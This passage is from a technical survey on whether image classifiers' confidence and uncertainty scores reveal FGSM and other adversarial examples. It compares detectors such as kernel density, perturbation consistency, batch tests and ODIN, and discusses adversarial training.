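Pang and colleagues report much better results for kernel density alone. In separating successful FGSM examples from clean images, it had an AUROC of 0.988 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.797 and 0.715 for confidence. Their CIFAR-10 network was more accurate than Feinman and colleagues' (about 93% against 83%), but they also left out unsuccessful examples and did not put noisy images in the accepted group. Both choices probably made the task easier.

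Their results for other attacks show when confidence is enough:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of kernel density |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.715 | 0.997 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the smallest change found | 0.995 | 0.953 |
| The same attack, required to produce a confident error | 0.000 | 0.754 |

An attack that seeks the smallest change stops just after the image crosses into another class. Confidence is low there, so it detects these examples slightly better than density does. If the attack continues until the model is confidently wrong, adversarial images tend to get higher confidence than clean ones. FGSM doesn't adjust its step to the image, so some examples land just across the boundary and others far beyond it. This may be why its AUROC for confidence falls between those for the other two cases.

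Kernel density can also react to harmless noise. Pang and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.04 per value to CIFAR-10 images. The network still classified most of the noisy images correctly, but their kernel densities differed clearly from those of clean images and overlapped with those of some attacked images.

A different training loss reduced this problem. The network first learns to give the true class zero probability and all other classes equal probability. Negating its logits then turns it into an ordinary classifier. With this method, noisy and clean images had similar densities. On CIFAR-10 FGSM examples, the AUROC of plain confidence rose from 0.715 to 0.926, while that of kernel density fell slightly, from 0.997 to 0.980.

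An attacker who knows about the density score can include it in the attack. Against the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, such an attack gave nearly every image a density above the median for the training images. People could not tell the altered images from the originals, but the network's confidence on the altered images was low. When Pang and colleagues also required the network to be confident in its wrong answer, no image kept a density that high, so the two scores together were harder to defeat than either one alone.

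Methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs often rely on the same features, but researchers seldom test them on attacks. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 methods that can be added to a trained network. They used attacks on the classifier, but not on the detector itself. They rated only two methods as even partly robust, both of which use Mahalanobis distance. Maximum softmax probability was among the other 14. Good detection of unfamiliar classes is therefore weak evidence that a score will detect an altered image of a familiar class.

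### Stability under small changes

A wrong answer that depends on a precise pixel pattern may change when a mild blur disturbs the pattern. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* turns this idea into a score. It applies six small changes to each image: a rotation of 2°, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression. Label stability, LS, is the share of changes that leave the predicted label the same. Confidence deviation, CD, is the average absolute change in the maximum softmax probability. The consistency score is

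CS = ½ LS + ½ (1 − CD)

If five of the six changes keep the label and confidence moves by 0.06 on average, the score is ½ × 0.833 + ½ × 0.94 = 0.89. CD ignores which class has the highest confidence. If every change switched an image from a 9 at 0.97 to a 4 at 0.97, its CD would be zero, and the label part alone would lower its score to 0.5.

On clean images, this score separates correct from incorrect predictions slightly less well than confidence does. For 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.904 for this score and 0.920 for confidence. The paper explains this with a short proof that the label can change only if the margin, the gap between the two largest logits, is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the change in the logits. With a margin of 3, for example, no logit change shorter than 2.12 can change the label. Small changes moved the logits of correctly and incorrectly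 classified images by similar amounts, so whether a label changed depended mostly on the margin, which can be computed from the original output.

An attack breaks this pattern by creating a large margin for the wrong class. The paper tested the same networks on PGD examples and on two sets of unfamiliar images:

| Score | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
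| Maximum softmax probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Movement of the hidden features under the six changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

Confidence was the best or nearly the best score on unfamiliar images, but the worst on attacked ones. Measuring how far the hidden features move worked best on attacked images and worst on images of house numbers. A researcher who tested scores on only one kind of input would probably choose a poor one for the other.

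The kind of small change also matters. With Gaussian noise alone, the AUROC of the consistency score on PGD examples fell to 0.583, 0.224 and 0.061. Random noise mostly cancels out across the pixels, as matched noise does in the toy classifier, so it has little effect on a confident error.

These results may not hold for FGSM, which the paper did not test. They also depend on an attacker who ignores the detector. When the attack put a heavy weight on keeping the wrong answer stable, the AUROC fell to 0.05 at a limit of 8/255, but only 9% of the attacks still changed the label. With a lighter weight, 86% still changed the label and the AUROC was 0.67, so an attacker could weaken the detector considerably with little loss of success.

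A stable prediction can also have badly calibrated confidence. One classifying layer in the paper, trained for only 50 steps, was right on 79.3% of images but had an average confidence of 25.5%. Its consistency score was 0.945, close to the 0.955 of a fully trained layer.

### Testing a batch instead of an image

Small differences that are unreliable for single images can become clear across a batch. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images could come from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. The test combines two statistics computed from the network's hidden features.

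The first statistic compares how spread out the clean images and the incoming batch are. A kernel gives each pair of images a similarity, which is 1 if their features are identical and approaches 0 as the features get further apart. The spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between different images in it, and the statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads. If the clean images have an average similarity of 0.7 and the incoming batch has 0.5, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5, and the statistic is 0.04. An attack may scatter the features or pull them together, so the spread can increase or decrease.

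The second statistic concerns the response to noise. For each image x, the researcher adds K random Gaussian perturbations δ₁ to δ_K, extracts the features each time and computes their covariance matrix:

Σ_x = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (φ(x + δ_k) − φ̄)(φ(x + δ_k) − φ̄)ᵀ

Here φ̄ is the average of the K feature vectors. The test then compares the covariance matrices of the incoming images with those of the clean ones. Like the consistency score, it measures stability under small changes, but it does not use the predicted label.

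A permutation test checks whether the combined difference is too large to be chance. It pools the clean and incoming images, randomly divides them into two sets many times, and recalculates the statistic each time. The batch fails if its original statistic exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones, so a batch of clean images has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

On CIFAR-10, this test flagged every batch of ten PGD examples made with a limit of 4/255. A leading earlier test, which mainly compares the average features of the two sets, flagged 29% of them. Zhou and colleagues report that with batches of 50, their test flagged essentially every batch at limits of 4/255 and above for all five of their attacks, including FGSM. When the attack was also optimized to keep the combined statistic small, the test still flagged 82% of batches of ten.

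Mixed batches are harder to flag, and combining statistics doesn't always improve detection. When 40 of the 50 images were clean and 10 were PGD examples, the combined test flagged 35% of batches, while the spread statistic alone flagged 78%.

The test checks for any difference from the clean reference set, so it could reject a batch because of a harmless change in lighting or camera rather than an attack. It also can't identify which images caused the rejection. Using it to compare confidence groups would require batches with matched noise as well as FGSM batches.

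### Running the gradient step in reverse

The FGSM step with the opposite sign can help to detect unfamiliar images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced a detector called ODIN, takes the label ŷ that the model predicts and moves the image towards higher confidence in it:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, ŷ))

The detector then uses the maximum softmax probability on x̃ as its score. To a first approximation, the step raises the logarithm of the score by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The step therefore helps when familiar images have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones, and ODIN relies on this pattern. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both score 0.50 at first, and their absolute gradient entries sum to 20 and 5, respectively. A step of 0.01 raises the scores to 0.61 and 0.53, so a threshold can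 now separate them.

In a two-class model, the gradient of the logarithm of the confidence p contains the factor 1 − p, so an image with a very high confidence, such as 0.999, would gain almost nothing. ODIN avoids this by dividing all the logits by a large constant before the softmax, which keeps the probabilities close to equal. The gradient then depends mainly on how steeply the logits change.

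The toy classifier shows that the method needs a model whose gradients vary from image to image. It applies the same weights to every image, so a reverse step of 0.1 raises the predicted class's logit by 3.92 for familiar and unfamiliar images alike and leaves their order unchanged.

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, apply the reverse step to a confidence score that the network learns. Their network has an extra output c between 0 and 1. During training, they replace its class probabilities p with c·p + (1 − c)·y, where y puts all the probability on the correct class. A low c moves the prediction toward the correct class but adds a penalty of −log c to the loss, so the network should learn to output a low c mainly for images it is likely to misclassify. At test time, they move the image a small step in the direction that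 raises c and use the new value of c as the score.

The reverse step is less promising for successful FGSM examples, because the predicted class is already wrong. In the toy classifier, a step towards higher confidence in that class repeats the attack. With ε = 0.1, the logit goes from −1.92 to −5.84, and confidence in the wrong class rises from 0.87 to 0.997. The reverse step is therefore better tested on out-of-distribution groups, with results for FGSM examples reported separately.

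### Which score answers which question

| Question | Suitable score | Main weakness on FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
| How sure does the model claim to be? | Maximum softmax probability | The claim can be high and wrong |
| Is the image ambiguous, or do plausible models disagree about it? | Predictive entropy together with mutual information | Both are low when every version makes the same confident error |
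| Has the model seen much evidence for any class? | Evidence total | A confident error requires a high total |
| Do the features resemble those of the training images? | Kernel density or Mahalanobis distance | Harmless noise can look suspicious too |
| Would the answer survive a slight change to the image? | Consistency score, or movement of the hidden features | The published results are for PGD, and attackers can include stability in their objective |
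| Does a batch differ from clean data? | A group test such as USAD | It can't identify the altered images, and harmless shifts can trigger it |
| Does the image belong to an unfamiliar class? | Confidence after a reverse step | The step can strengthen the wrong answer |

A test of whether a model's confidence can be trusted should start with maximum softmax probability, because that is the number a hospital or other user would normally act on. If it stays high on successful FGSM examples while kernel density falls, the network's features show that the inputs are unusual, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect this. A separate detector could use that information, but the model's confidence would still fail the test.

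## Reading confidence as the perturbation grows

The same model can look suitably cautious at one step size and badly overconfident at another. A confidence test therefore needs a range of step sizes, from zero up to a step large enough that the model misclassifies nearly every image.

### Drawing the curves

The horizontal axis shows ε on the original 0–1 pixel scale. Accuracy and average confidence on the FGSM examples share the vertical axis, since both run from 0 to 1. The gap between the two lines, average confidence minus accuracy, shows how overconfident the model is at each ε. A second pair of lines shows the same two measures for matched noise at the same values of ε. All four lines start from the clean results at ε = 0.

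Out-of-distribution images have no ε, so the average confidence on each dataset is a horizontal line on the plot. For Hein and colleagues' digit network, these lines would be at 0.82 for handwritten letters and 0.65 for clothing.

If confidence falls as much on matched noise as on FGSM examples, the model may be responding only to the size of the change. If the FGSM line drops to the level of the clothing images, the model's confidence is as low on altered digits as on pictures with no digit.

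The values of ε should be closest together where accuracy is falling, because confidence usually changes fastest there. It also helps to mark the ε at which people begin to doubt the original label, since low confidence beyond that point may be appropriate.

### A sweep of the toy classifier

In the toy classifier, the logit starts at 2 and FGSM lowers it by 39.2 × ε. The last column of the table gives the range within one standard deviation for matched noise, ignoring clipping.

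| ε | Logit | Prediction | Confidence | Entropy (bits) | Confidence under matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | Right | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 1.22 | Right | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | Right | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.87–0.89 |
| 0.1 | −1.92 | Wrong | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.87–0.89 |
| 0.25 | −7.80 | Wrong | 0.9996 | 0.005 | 0.84–0.91 |

Confidence falls until the image reaches the boundary between the classes at ε = 0.051, then rises again as the model assigns more probability to the wrong class. At ε = 0.102, confidence is back to 0.88, its value on the clean image. With the same model and image, a researcher would conclude that FGSM produces confusing inputs after testing only ε = 0.05, but that it produces confident errors after testing only ε = 0.25.

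Unlike confidence, the probability of the correct class falls steadily as the perturbation grows, from 0.88 to 0.77, 0.51, 0.13 and 0.0004. Plotting the two together makes the crossing easy to see, but the correct-class probability requires the true label, so it can't serve as a warning in ordinary use.

With more than two classes, the top two tie at a decision boundary, so confidence there is at most 0.5, and it can be much lower if other classes also have substantial probability. A deep network's confidence can also change less regularly as the perturbation grows, because FGSM moves the image in a straight line set by the gradient at the clean image. That line may pass through a third class's region or leave the region where the wrong class is most likely.

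### What an average hides

Images cross the decision boundary at different step sizes, so an average over many images can hide the fall and rise in each image's confidence. Suppose the toy classifier receives three images with clean logits of 1, 2 and 6. The table shows its confidence on each, with errors marked "wrong".

| ε | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average of all | Average of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
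| 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.87 | No errors |
| 0.05 | 0.72, wrong | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.95, wrong | 0.87, wrong | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.15 | 0.99, wrong | 0.98, wrong | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.16 | 0.99, wrong | 0.99, wrong | 0.57, wrong | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.999, wrong | 0.997, wrong | 0.86, wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At ε = 0.15 the model is almost certain of its wrong answers on two of the three images and close to 50% confident in its correct answer on the third. Its average confidence is 0.83, slightly below the clean average. Because this average combines successful and failed adversarial examples, it hides both facts and makes the model look mildly cautious.

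Separating the errors helps, but their average confidence can then fall simply because a new error joins the group. Between ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.16 the average drops from 0.99 to 0.85, although the model's confidence in the two existing errors has not fallen. The drop comes entirely from the third image, which has just crossed the boundary. A researcher can avoid this by following a fixed set of images through the whole sweep, or by measuring each image's ε as a multiple of the smallest step that changes its label.

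Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, measured these curves using NAS-Bench-201, a collection of small image classifiers that repeat a simple building block. The block has six connections, each with five possible operations, which gives 15,625 designs, of which 6,466 are distinct. The researchers attacked a trained network of every distinct design with FGSM, at steps from 0.1/255 to 8/255 and at 255/255, and recorded average confidence separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

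On CIFAR-10, confidence in correct predictions fell as ε grew. Confidence in incorrect predictions rose at first, then fell beyond a certain ε. The toy classifier also becomes less confident as the input approaches its decision boundary and more confident after the input crosses it, but its confidence then keeps rising.

One possible cause of the final fall is that newly misclassified images joined the group with low confidence, as the third image does above. Another is that a long straight step took images past the region where the network was most confident. Group averages can't distinguish between these causes. The largest step is of little use for judging recognition because, with clipping, a step of 255/255 erases the photograph by setting each colour value to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its gradient.

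### Early tests of uncertain models

Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, plotted accuracy and entropy against ε for their own model, an ordinary network, a dropout network and two simpler Bayesian networks. Their model is a Bayesian network that can represent complicated distributions over its weights, and it averages the predictions from 100 sets of weights. They left ensembles out of the comparison because the ensemble method they used already trains on adversarial examples.

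On MNIST, their model's accuracy dropped almost immediately to near chance, while its entropy rose almost to the maximum. The dropout network kept more of its accuracy, but its top class had an average probability above 0.7.

Entropy that high means the model must have spread its probability over nearly all the digits. The maximum for ten digits is 3.32 bits. A crossing between two classes can't explain the high entropy, because equal probability on two digits and none on the other eight gives only 1 bit.

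This model would also appear well calibrated, with confidence and accuracy both at about 10%. But it had stopped recognising digits, including some at the smaller steps that people could probably still read. Its response suits a system that should reject altered images. For recognition, the dropout network's higher accuracy is an advantage, even though it was too confident in its errors.

The result did not hold for photographs. When Louizos and Welling repeated the test on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, every method was overconfident, including their own. They suggest that adversarial examples are harder to avoid when there are more input values, but say this needs further investigation. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as a digit image. If the shift in the logit grows with the square root of that number, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe, it would be roughly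 twice as large for CIFAR-10. However, researchers disagree about the effect of image size.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, used the same set-up with an evidential model. Their training directly encourages uncertainty on errors by penalising evidence for wrong classes. If the model can't classify an image correctly, the penalty pushes its total evidence towards zero, which gives every class the same probability.

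Sensoy and colleagues report that their model was very uncertain about its wrong predictions under FGSM on both MNIST and five-class CIFAR-10. On MNIST, dropout had the highest accuracy but was highly confident in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the other methods were overconfident. The curves average over all examples, correct and incorrect, so they best support the claim about errors at perturbation sizes where most predictions are wrong.

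The two CIFAR-10 tests may not have used the same classes. Louizos and Welling trained on airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, whereas Sensoy and colleagues list these as the five classes they left out. But Sensoy and colleagues report the same clean accuracies for the older methods as Louizos and Welling, so they may have listed the included classes as the excluded ones by mistake.

Sensoy and colleagues express entropy as a percentage of its maximum so that they can compare five-class and ten-class models. This percentage depends on how a model spreads probability across all the classes, so it shouldn't be read as the opposite of confidence. A digit model that gives one digit a probability of 0.7 has 27% of the maximum entropy if the rest goes to a single other digit, and 55% if the rest is spread evenly over the other nine. A model can therefore still be 70% confident when its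 entropy curve is halfway up the plot.

### Comparing the curve with noise and unfamiliar images

Neither of those tests included noise as a control. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) added this control in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*. They trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST and attacked each with FGSM, using the gradient of its average prediction over 100 samples. They then added Gaussian noise of increasing standard deviation to the same test images.

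The three uncertainty scores were entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of samples that disagree with the most common prediction. If 70 of 100 samples predict a 9, the variation ratio is 0.30. All three scores rose as the FGSM step grew, and they rose very similarly under noise. But for most of the networks, accuracy fell much faster under FGSM than under noise.

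Rawat and colleagues conclude that Bayesian networks may treat adversarial images as far from the training data, and that the networks' uncertainty could help detect attacks. The noise results suggest a weakness in this approach. Suppose that at some perturbation size, a network classifies 90% of noisy digits correctly but only 20% of FGSM digits, and is equally uncertain about both. Its uncertainty can't be appropriate for both groups, and a detector based on it would reject the noisy digits along with the FGSM ones.

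A closer comparison in the paper used FGSM with ε = 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Before clipping, both changes have a Euclidean length of about 14, compared with about 9 for a typical digit. With changes this large, some loss of confidence is reasonable whether or not an attacker is involved. The FGSM examples also came from a separate network, so they were probably weaker than a direct attack.

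The same four networks were not reliably uncertain far from the training data either. One was highly confident on two kinds of pure noise, although its uncertainty rose sharply under even very small FGSM changes. A rise in uncertainty on attacked digits is therefore weak evidence that a model's uncertainty reflects distance from its training data.

Feinman and colleagues found that the perturbation's direction had some effect when they compared each FGSM digit with a noisy version of the same image. Average curves can look alike even when paired images differ, so both comparisons are worth making.

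In *Deep pNML*, Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019) compared FGSM examples with out-of-distribution images. Their score, the regret, measures how easily a network can learn any label for a given image. For each possible label, they add the image with that label to the training set, train the network a little more and record the probability it now gives that label. The regret is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities.

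Suppose the extra training gives "cat" a probability of 0.98, "dog" 0.30 and each of the eight other classes 0.02. These sum to 1.44, and the regret, the base-10 logarithm of the sum, is 0.16. If the extra training instead gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.8, the sum would be 8 and the regret 0.90. A high regret means that the training data do little to rule out any of the labels.

The test used CIFAR-10 images and FGSM examples made with a different network. The pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the table also gives each step on the 0–1 scale.

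| Reported ε | ε on a 0–1 scale | Accuracy of the ordinary network | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92% | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 77% | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 68% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 26% | 0.33 |

The regret rose with the step size except at the smallest step, but more slowly than accuracy fell. On clean images, 99% of the predictions with a regret below 0.23 were correct. At ε = 0.01 the average regret was still below that threshold, although about a third of the predictions were wrong. An average doesn't describe every image, but a threshold that works on clean images would probably miss many of these errors.

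FGSM images were also much less distinct from clean images than unfamiliar images were. Bibas and colleagues measured the divergence between the distribution of regret on each group and the distribution on clean images. It was 0.67 for the strongest FGSM step, compared with 2.95 for house numbers and 3.58 for random noise. On a plot, the FGSM line would stay well below the horizontal lines for unfamiliar images, even after accuracy had fallen to 26%. The test was small, with 500 FGSM examples and 100 images in each unfamiliar group, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

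Combining the probabilities into a prediction reduced the loss from errors. At the largest step, the average loss fell from 3.22 to 1.72 with almost no change in accuracy, because the wrong predictions were less confident.

### Why results point in opposite directions

Recent results differ on whether uncertainty rises or falls under attack. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that it often falls. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and applying a softmax to the similarities. They attacked it on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 1/255 per value. Accuracy dropped from 88% to 10% under one iterative attack and to 3% under another, while uncertainty was often lower than on the clean images. They report the same trend on several other datasets.

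*AEGIS*, whose tests include FGSM, reports the opposite, with uncertainty rising on attacked inputs. The table sets the CLIP result beside the older ones.

| Study | Model and images | Attack, with ε on a 0–1 scale | Score | Result on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louizos and Welling | Bayesian network, digits | FGSM, a range of steps | Entropy | Rises almost to the maximum |
| Louizos and Welling | Bayesian network, five-class CIFAR-10 | FGSM, a range of steps | Entropy | Too low |
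| Sensoy and colleagues | Evidential network, both datasets | FGSM, a range of steps | Entropy | High on errors |
| Rawat and colleagues | Four Bayesian networks, digits | FGSM, up to at least 0.5 | Entropy and two measures of disagreement | Rises, much as it does under noise |
| Bibas and colleagues | Ordinary network with extra training, CIFAR-10 | FGSM from another network, up to 0.025 | Regret | Rises, but far less than on unfamiliar images |
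| Lu and colleagues | CLIP, CIFAR-10 | Two iterative attacks, 0.004 | Uncertainty from class evidence | Often falls |

The size of the change can't explain the CLIP result on its own, because CLIP became more certain at a smaller limit than the largest step in the regret test, where uncertainty rose. Confidence depends on how far the change moves the image past the decision boundary, and that distance varies with the model and the attack as well as with ε.

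The type of attack probably matters most, because an iterative attack can keep raising the loss after the predicted label has changed. Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was usually less confident on FGSM examples than on clean images, but more confident on virtually all examples from an iterative attack.

How much an attack can lower a model's uncertainty also depends on how uncertain the model is on clean images. A good digit network has almost no uncertainty there, so an attack can hardly lower it. CLIP's uncertainty can fall more, partly because Lu and colleagues divide the similarities by 0.07 before the softmax, which produces softer probabilities than CLIP's own setting.

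Suppose a clean image has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 with three classes. Dividing these by 0.07 before the softmax gives a confidence of 0.58, while dividing by 0.01 gives 0.993. If an attack raises the similarity with a wrong class to 0.40, and the other two end up at 0.25 and 0.20, confidence rises to 0.85 with the first divisor and almost 1 with the second. The same change in similarities therefore raises confidence by 0.27 in one case and by less than 0.01 in the other.

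The models also differ in how they were trained. The evidential model is trained to produce little evidence when it would be wrong, and Bayesian networks average over many sets of weights. CLIP has neither safeguard. Such training isn't always enough, since the Bayesian model was still overconfident on five-class CIFAR-10. That comparison changed the images and used a larger version of the network, but kept the attack, the score and the kind of model the same. The other studies differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributes.

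### Mistaking a boundary for detection

The toy classifier's confidence drops to 0.51 near the boundary, even though the classifier has no information about attacks and its logit falls at the same rate throughout the sweep. A fall in confidence therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has detected something odd about the image.

Extending the sweep to larger perturbations helps show why confidence fell. If confidence recovers as the model settles on a wrong class, the earlier fall came from crossing a decision boundary. If confidence stays low after nearly every prediction has become wrong, the model may be responding to something unusual in the input, but a comparison with noise of the same size is still needed to check whether the size of the change alone explains it.

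By this standard, the high entropy of Louizos and Welling's model on MNIST is fairly strong evidence of a real response, since it persisted after accuracy had fallen almost to chance. The regret results are less clear because Bibas and colleagues stopped at a step size where the network still classified 26% of the images correctly, so many of the others may have been close to a decision boundary. A larger step might have raised the regret further or lowered it.

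### Comparing step sizes between papers

The ε values printed in different papers can be very misleading when compared directly, because they use different scales. Jung and colleagues write ε = 1 above some of their results, meaning 1/255, or about 0.004 on the 0–1 scale. Bibas and colleagues' step of 0.05 is 0.025 on that scale, and Rawat and colleagues' 0.5 is already on it. The largest printed value of the three, 1, is therefore the smallest change, less than a hundredth the size of Rawat and colleagues' 0.5.

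Converting the scale makes the changes comparable in size but not in difficulty. A step of 0.1 leaves most MNIST digits easy to read, but it can hide much of the detail in a small photograph. When two models or datasets differ a lot, comparing confidence at the same accuracy is more informative, for example at the step where each model first gets half of the images wrong.

### The limits of a one-step attack

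FGSM tries only one direction for each image, so a model can resist it and still make many confident errors on nearby images. The NAS-Bench-201 results show how much robustness to FGSM can differ from robustness to other attacks. Jung and colleagues searched NAS-Bench-201 for good designs, once by clean accuracy and once by accuracy under FGSM. They then tested the chosen designs against several attacks with the same perturbation limit of 1/255, including APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs.

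| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for clean accuracy | 94.7% | 64.0% | 41.2% | 18.7% |
| Chosen for FGSM accuracy | 93.9% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 23.2% |
| Best design in the collection for each column | 94.7% | 69.2% | 58.9% | 54.0% |

The first two rows are averages over 100 runs of local search, which changes a design a little at a time. When the search chose designs by FGSM, it found ones that were almost the best possible against FGSM and slightly better against the other attacks. But those designs classified only 23% of images correctly under APGD, while another design in the collection classified 54% correctly.

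FGSM was not much stronger than Square Attack, which uses no gradient and instead tries random changes, keeping the ones that help the attack. In tests by Jung and colleagues, the designs chosen for clean accuracy were 69.6% accurate under Square Attack and 64.0% accurate under FGSM.

These figures are for accuracy, but the same caution applies to confidence. A model that is confidently wrong on readable FGSM examples has already failed, but a good result is much weaker evidence. It shows only that the model was right or suitably unsure at one point for each image and step size, and an iterative attack may find a confident error within the same perturbation limit. Scores that flag FGSM examples have also failed against attackers who take the score into account.

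The same plot can include a line for an iterative attack, with the same values of ε as its per-pixel limits. In the toy classifier, this line would coincide with the FGSM line because the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere, so many small steps end at the same image as one large step. In a deep network, a gap between the two lines shows how much of the iterative attack's effect the single step misses. If confidence falls under FGSM but rises under the iterative attack, the fall comes from the one-step method and shouldn't count in the model's favour.

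## How training on the examples changes confidence

Researchers also train networks on FGSM examples, which changes their confidence on such examples later. The training target for each altered image can be the original label, that label with less than full confidence, or no class at all. These targets match the three standards for judging a model's answer. A network trained towards the original label can recognise most altered images and still be very confident about the ones it gets wrong.

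### The original label

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set and keeps their labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM by minimising a weighted average of two losses:

α J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term of the training objective is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM version. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" sets the weight α to 0.5, which was a first guess, and generates new examples throughout training so that the attack keeps up with the changing network.

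With ε = 0.25 on digits, training on FGSM examples reduced a maxout network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%, compared with 97.6% before. Confident errors became much rarer, but confidence was still a poor way to detect those that remained. The two averages cover different images, so they don't show how far confidence fell on any particular digit.

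Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped. A network trained with a random change of ±0.25 to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.3%. With uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25, the figures were 90.4% and 97.8%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so noisy digits are rarely much harder to classify than clean ones, and the network learns little from them.

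The toy classifier shows how this training can lower confidence in general. Its logit is 2 on the clean image and −1.92 on the FGSM version at ε = 0.1. If training could only rescale its weights and constant, the average of the two losses would be lowest with both logits close to zero. The classifier would then be about 51% confident on either image, so reducing its overconfidence on the FGSM version would also reduce its confidence on the clean image. A deep network can avoid this by keeping its output nearly constant around each training image while still giving different answers to different images. On digits, Goodfellow and colleagues' training slightly reduced the clean error, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

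Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, average the predictions of several networks, often five, each trained on clean images and their FGSM versions. This adversarial training is meant to make each network's predictions smoother. If a network is trained to give the same label to an image and to a nearby point where its loss should be higher, its probabilities should change more slowly around that image.

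In *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, Tomani and Buettner (2020) tested deep ensembles on digits altered in nine ways, such as zooming along one axis. They measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error was 0.242 for the ensemble and 0.243 for a single network with dropout. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble's error was much lower, at 0.178 against 0.329. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from training on FGSM examples and how much came from averaging the networks' predictions.

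*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) makes a much larger comparison. It pairs 71 networks, adversarially trained on many kinds of attack, with ordinary networks of the same design, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, even on clean images. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary CIFAR networks were more confident when wrong than when right, while the confidence of the adversarially trained ones still helped distinguish errors from correct answers.

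That advantage mostly disappeared under the gradient-free Square Attack, where ordinary networks detected their own errors almost as well. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks overfit the attacks used in training. Some of the adversarially trained networks had also been trained on extra data that their ordinary partners had not, so those pairs differed in more than the use of attacks in training.

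A network with lower confidence can still be poorly calibrated if its confidence in correct answers is too low. Grabinski and colleagues found that the adversarially trained networks were not always better calibrated, especially on clean images. But their calibration figures are hard to use, because they report an average error of 0.67 for ordinary networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, which seems implausible for networks that are both accurate and confident.

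### The original label with doubt

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, trained networks to classify attacked images correctly but with low confidence. A Prior Network outputs the parameters α_k of a Dirichlet distribution, as an evidential model does. The training target for α_k is β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, and the researcher chooses β separately for clean and attacked images.

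With their example values and ten classes, the targets are:

| Image | β | Parameter for the correct class | Total of all parameters | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 101 | 110 | 0.92 |
| Attacked | 1 | 2 | 11 | 0.18 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |

For an attacked image, the training target still gives the correct class the highest probability, but it gives each of the other classes 0.09. The target's entropy is 3.28 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, so its confidence is much closer to that of "no class" than to that of an ordinary label. A larger β would make the target more confident.

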